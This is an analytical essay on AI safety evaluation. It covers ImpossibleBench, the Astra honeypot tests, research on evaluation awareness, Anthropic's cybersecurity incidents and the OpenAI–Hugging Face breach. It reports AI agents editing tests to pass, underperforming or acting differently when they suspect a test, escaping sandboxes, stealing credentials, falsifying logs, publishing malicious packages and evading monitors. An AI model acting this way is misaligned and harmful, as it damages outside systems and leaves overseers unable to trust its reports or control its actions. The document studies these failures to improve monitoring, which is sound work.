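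*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two established sets of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains bugs in real software projects with many files. Both use automatic tests to check a model's code. The researchers had a language model change these tests so that they contradicted the written task. A "one-off" change alters the expected result of a test, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5. The model being tested is instructed to follow the written task, to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, and not to edit them. It can therefore pass the tests only by breaking these instructions.

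This design nearly eliminates false alarms, the main weakness of refusals and classifiers as signals. To ensure this, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered SWE-bench test, and discarded any test that either solution passed. The design misses failed attempts at cheating, so the rate at which models try to cheat is at least the measured cheating rate.

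GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned a value that compared as equal to anything.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser wording and 1% with the strictest. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and call for a human worked much better there, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A model that behaves well in one setup may therefore cheat in another.

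Because a model can pass these tasks only by cheating, they can also be used to test other methods of detecting cheating. Language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

### Astra's clean result

OpenAI built its own decoys after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, an agent has to hack a target and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure. One hiding place was an internal software package registry with a security flaw. The agent had no permission to attack the registry, but doing so was only about as hard as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

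OpenAI reported on September 1, 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. The system card lists 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of its runs, so it nearly always failed without trying to reach the forbidden systems.

Astra is the better hacker, so inability probably doesn't explain its zero. It may respect limits, it may have recognized the test, or its training may have covered similar cases. Each of these would produce a zero, so only other evidence can distinguish them.

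OpenAI says it built no honeypot training environments for this test, although Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. If so, Astra had not been trained on this kind of test, but it may have generalized from those penalties. The card's other results suggest that it generalized quite widely.

| Behavior tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
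| Trying to get around an automatic reviewer's denial | 5% | 0% |
| Working around access errors and warnings | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing unauthorized or harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the tests on denials and warnings after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have trained on them. The 19% mostly concerns low-stakes situations, but it means Astra doesn't respect every limit.

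The card also reports a more worrying result from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For example, it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra obeys stated limits much better than it infers unstated ones. The honeypot test didn't state the limit either, so its result of zero did not carry over even to a closely related situation.

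It is harder to rule out that Astra recognized the decoy as a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort and 41.1% at the next-highest effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that second level. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. On the honeypot, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible. Sol's reasoning also covered how the honeypot was constructed, yet Sol attacked in more than half of its runs, so suspicion alone doesn't guarantee good behavior.

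Astra's reasoning is also weaker evidence than Sol's. When instructed to change the form or content of its reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra may therefore recognize a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI tried to correct for models recognizing tests by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of the replays and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This suggests a real improvement in ordinary coding work, unless Astra recognized many replays as tests without saying so.

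### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. They asked each model up to five differently worded questions per record and used the share of "test" answers as the record's score. The chance that a model scored a test record above a real one ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

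The result partly depends on which model produced the records. In a separate experiment with real-use records, this factor explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude's records more natural than most others. Direct questions also measure only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and the thought might not occur to it while working. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the model answers honestly.

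Researchers can count how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found mentions of testing extremely rare in its tests and warned that models were probably sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it.

With open models, researchers can also examine internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes from pairs of prompts that introduced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models studied, the best probe ranked test questions and real chats correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses would show it. The probes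 may partly detect differences in style between chats and test questions. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

### How behavior changes when a model expects a test

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in a blackmail scenario like the one Lee and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it called the scenario a test. This difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behavior, because a model already inclined toward blackmail might reason differently about whether the scenario is real.

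Directly changing a model's belief that it is being tested gives better evidence. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on the company's misalignment tests after recognizing them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used a similar method on open reasoning models and found that awareness of testing significantly affected safety behavior, but the effect varied by model.

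Experiments that edit what models say about being tested have had conflicting results. According to a review by Heidari and colleagues, Aranguri and Bloom found that mentions of testing made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed such mentions in eight open models on four benchmarks and found little effect. The second study is broader, but a model may still recognize a test after its mentions of testing are removed.

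Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add certain annotations to their code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every mention of testing that they could detect, the gap between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Heidari and colleagues also cite work by Deckenbach and others, who fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. A developer who discards the runs that mention testing therefore can't assume that the remaining runs show how the model behaves in real use.

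Making tests harder to recognize seems more promising. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. OpenAI's replays have the advantage of starting from tasks that somebody really wanted done. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

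### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The opposite mistake can cause direct harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. Anthropic initially considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

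In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then reran the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, about the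 same as without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

This suggests that belief in a simulation was partly an excuse. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company without that excuse. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. A clear notice that access was prohibited stopped the attack, but more evidence that the company was real did not. As in ImpossibleBench, a working way to quit might have prevented much of the misconduct. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken task, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic reran an internal research model's incident with a way to quit, the model always gave up within four steps of losing its target.

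Anthropic found no definite cause for the biased reasoning, but suggests that models may lean toward assuming a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that a website was fake. The websites were fake, but the same reasoning is dangerous when the model is wrong. Training should therefore discourage such actions even in obvious simulations.

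Mythos 5's belief that nothing was real also made monitoring less effective. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Training on decoy tasks can help correct the behavior. Anthropic had early versions of tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version of the model trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But a developer who trains on these decoys needs different ones for testing.

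Anthropic has since added a simulated version of the incidents to its tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The test therefore can't show whether they would have stopped on real systems.

### What a clean result proves

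Even without recognition, a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model breaks the rules with probability *p* in each independent run, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through *n* runs without a violation. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 violations in a million similar tasks. The developer would need about 300,000 runs without a violation to lower that upper limit to one in 100,000.

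Repeating the same few tasks doesn't give 300 independent results. If the developer runs each of 10 tasks 30 times, and the model's behavior depends entirely on the task, the developer has only 10 independent observations. The model might still cheat on up to 26% of such tasks.

The evidence is weakened in a similar way if the model recognizes tests. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes half of the 300 runs, only the other 150 are informative. The limit for unrecognized situations then rises to about 2%, or to 9.5% if the model recognizes 90% of the runs. The developer usually can't tell which runs to exclude.

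The card reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the honeypot test, which suggests at least 400 runs. If the runs were independent, the absence of attacks on the honeypot would mean that Astra's attack rate there is at most about 0.75%. In the UK AI Security Institute's challenges, Astra attacked forbidden targets at 16 times that limit. These results are consistent because the limit applies only to situations that Astra responds to as it does to the test.

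## The warnings before the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

OpenAI built its decoy flags after an incident in which work continued despite warnings. In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach lasted from July 11 to 13. In its technical report, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when its staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong.

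| Date | Signal | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none | 46 days before the breach |
| June 27 | Alert about a scan of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Alert after an outage | Repairs, then tests resumed on July 7 | 6 days before |
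| July 19 | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and discovered the breach | 6 days after it ended |

### Three alarms before the breach

The first warning came during training, when agents that OpenAI meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By May 26, some had also reached the internet through that server. An internal team saw examples of both behaviors, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this team could stop a training run or whom it told. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the notes.

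Stopping in May would have delayed the training of a research model. OpenAI doesn't say by how long, but when it repaired the same server in July, hacking tests resumed within about two days. Continuing also did harm, because the model behind most of the breach trained while the message board and internet access were available. In one of the training runs that produced it, serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply, and OpenAI says training reinforced the behavior. Ignoring an alarm during training can therefore leave the developer with a model that behaves worse.

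The June 27 alert reached people who could have recommended a stop. Responders traced the network scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. But they knew that agents had gone beyond their task, and stopping would have meant losing one test run that OpenAI could repeat later.

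OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. One plausible reason is that a network scan seems normal in a test that instructs agents to hack. The responders may also have felt that finding the source of the alarm resolved it. They had ruled out an outside intruder but had not established that the agents were allowed to do what they were doing.

On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage, and an investigation the next day revealed the administrator-level compromise. This time OpenAI responded quickly, taking the server offline, canceling the agents' credentials, blocking the route they had used and telling the software's maker about the flaw. It had a rebuilt server running early on July 6.

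The repair was a reasonable security measure, but it addressed only the fault in the server and not the agents' persistence in getting around restrictions. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board later that day. The people in charge had already shown that they could suspend the tests. Keeping only the hacking tests suspended while someone studied the agents' behavior would have delayed some measurements, but it might also have brought together what the staff had seen in May and what the responders had found in June.

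### The alarm that led to the discovery

None of OpenAI's alarms ended the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

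At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity on accounts connected with the internal server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Starting at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which might eventually have let them interfere with the alarm. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented the theft.

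Even after deciding to stop, OpenAI did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until July 20. It reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A company that plans to rely on alarms needs to know in advance how to find and stop everything an alarm might concern.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, although its wording varies. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

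### Classifiers that record without blocking

OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for these tests. The classifiers normally block dangerous hacking requests, such as those that make up ExploitGym. With them on, OpenAI would have measured the safeguards and learned little about what the model could do.

Blocking would have spoiled the measurement, which is a good reason to turn it off, but the classifiers could still have recorded what they would have blocked. This is perhaps the clearest case for using a classifier as a tripwire, because recording would not have affected the measurement. OpenAI has since done this in its honeypot tests, where the safeguards ran in "observation-only mode".

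Recording alone would not have been enough, however, because a useful alarm for a hacking test has to react to attacks on the wrong target. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged risky ExploitGym answers as unsafe, as expected when the assigned task is to write an attack. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were 20,000 agents and a classifier flagged them all, only 3.5% of the flagged agents would be attackers, the same share as if agents were chosen at random.

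Stopping an agent after such an alarm would do little harm to the measurement. Once an agent searches another company's servers for help with its task, its result no longer shows whether it can solve the task as intended.

The need to measure ability also doesn't explain why OpenAI ran these tests without its chain-of-thought monitors, which can raise an alert without blocking anything. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

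### Testing the monitors with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested its current safeguards on records of the agents' actions. It concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers' agents normally have. Attempts to compromise surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI has since said it believes the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident.

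These results make it plausible that the agents' behavior was detectable. They are weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI knew what to look for. While investigating, it improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behavior involved, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement was included in the monitor it used for the one-day claim. It also gives no false positive rate for the test, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every difficult hacking task would have caught this incident too.

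The agents' reasoning was also unusually easy to monitor because they openly discussed stolen credentials and unauthorized attacks in it. Later models may not do this. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that they tend to do so without instruction.

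Paging staff one day before the breach would have given OpenAI less notice than any of the three warnings it received. Better detection might have given staff clearer evidence, but it would have helped only if they had stopped the agents.

### What the independent investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board, which about 1,200 agents had used. The investigators agree with OpenAI that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, said so explicitly in their reasoning, and wrote much more about fooling automatic checks than about deceiving people.

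The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that they were searching for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's shorter account describes this motive too. The motive matters for monitoring because an alarm designed to detect stolen answers could miss an agent studying the scorer.

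A more serious tension concerns the records themselves. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions or results in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different records from the ones the investigators received, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but could not rule out subtler ones. If agents can alter what a monitor reads, the monitor needs a second source of evidence, such as network logs that the agents can't reach.

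The agents could also have raised the alarm themselves, but a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that it had nobody to notify, and another that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. A reporting tool like the one Lee and colleagues tested would have given the first agent a way to notify someone, although agents rarely use such tools without training.

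The investigation can't show whether OpenAI's alarms or its responses were adequate, because its agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the company's response and the planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that the missing classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

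### Pausing by default

In August OpenAI introduced rules that rely less on a responder's judgment that work can continue. OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

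OpenAI is also building software that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It is adding tripwires that use decoys to its research systems, along with automatic probes that check whether its controls still work. It plans further rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Under the new rule, the June 27 responders would have had to justify continuing. But they could still have cleared the alarm and carried on if they considered an alarm "false" once someone traced it to a known test. The rule works only if responders must show that the agents had permission for what they did. It also applies only to the most serious alerts, and OpenAI was still defining its severity levels when it published the technical report.

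The two steps together can take an hour. During the breach, agents shared stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. An alarm that started only then could have been too late to prevent the first theft, but it would still have come long before most of the damage, because the agents took most of a day to spread from one part of Hugging Face's systems to several others.

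Pausing by default also means pausing for some false alarms. Suppose a needless pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost work, and a justified one prevents $20 million in damage. The policy is then worthwhile if there are fewer than 200 needless pauses for each justified one. If the monitor pages staff 500 times a year, one page is real, and staff clear 90% of the false alarms in time to avoid a pause, about 50 needless pauses remain. They cost about $5 million, well below the $20 million in damage prevented. With 5,000 pages and one real, the needless pauses cost about $50 million, so the policy loses money.

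At 5,000 alarms a year, staff would also have to judge nearly 14 a day. If this made them careless and they dismissed the real alarm half the time, the expected benefit would fall to $10 million. A default to pause can't help once someone has wrongly dismissed the alarm.

Pausing one suspicious agent is much less disruptive than halting a whole training program, and OpenAI is developing tools to stop work by agent, test or type of task. For customers who use Astra through ChatGPT or Codex, the monitor may ask the user to review an action before the agent continues, so a false alarm is less disruptive. The incident itself led to much more disruptive pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28.

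### An alarm that should never go off

OpenAI says that its safeguards, including monitoring, "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and that it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. This aim makes sense because agents may act faster than people can respond to an alarm.

However, a lack of alerts alone can't show that OpenAI has achieved this aim, because a monitor that isn't connected to a test raises no alerts either, as happened in July. Pachocki says that, without a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, being able to check alignment methods is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves. On that view, developers still need monitoring as alignment gets better, because they use it to find out whether alignment has improved.

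Developers can learn more from the absence of alarms if they sometimes trigger the alarm themselves. OpenAI's automatic probes could test its technical controls this way. Occasional realistic alarms could also test the human response, if staff didn't know they were exercises. An exercise that reproduced the June 27 alert would show whether today's responders would stop the agents.
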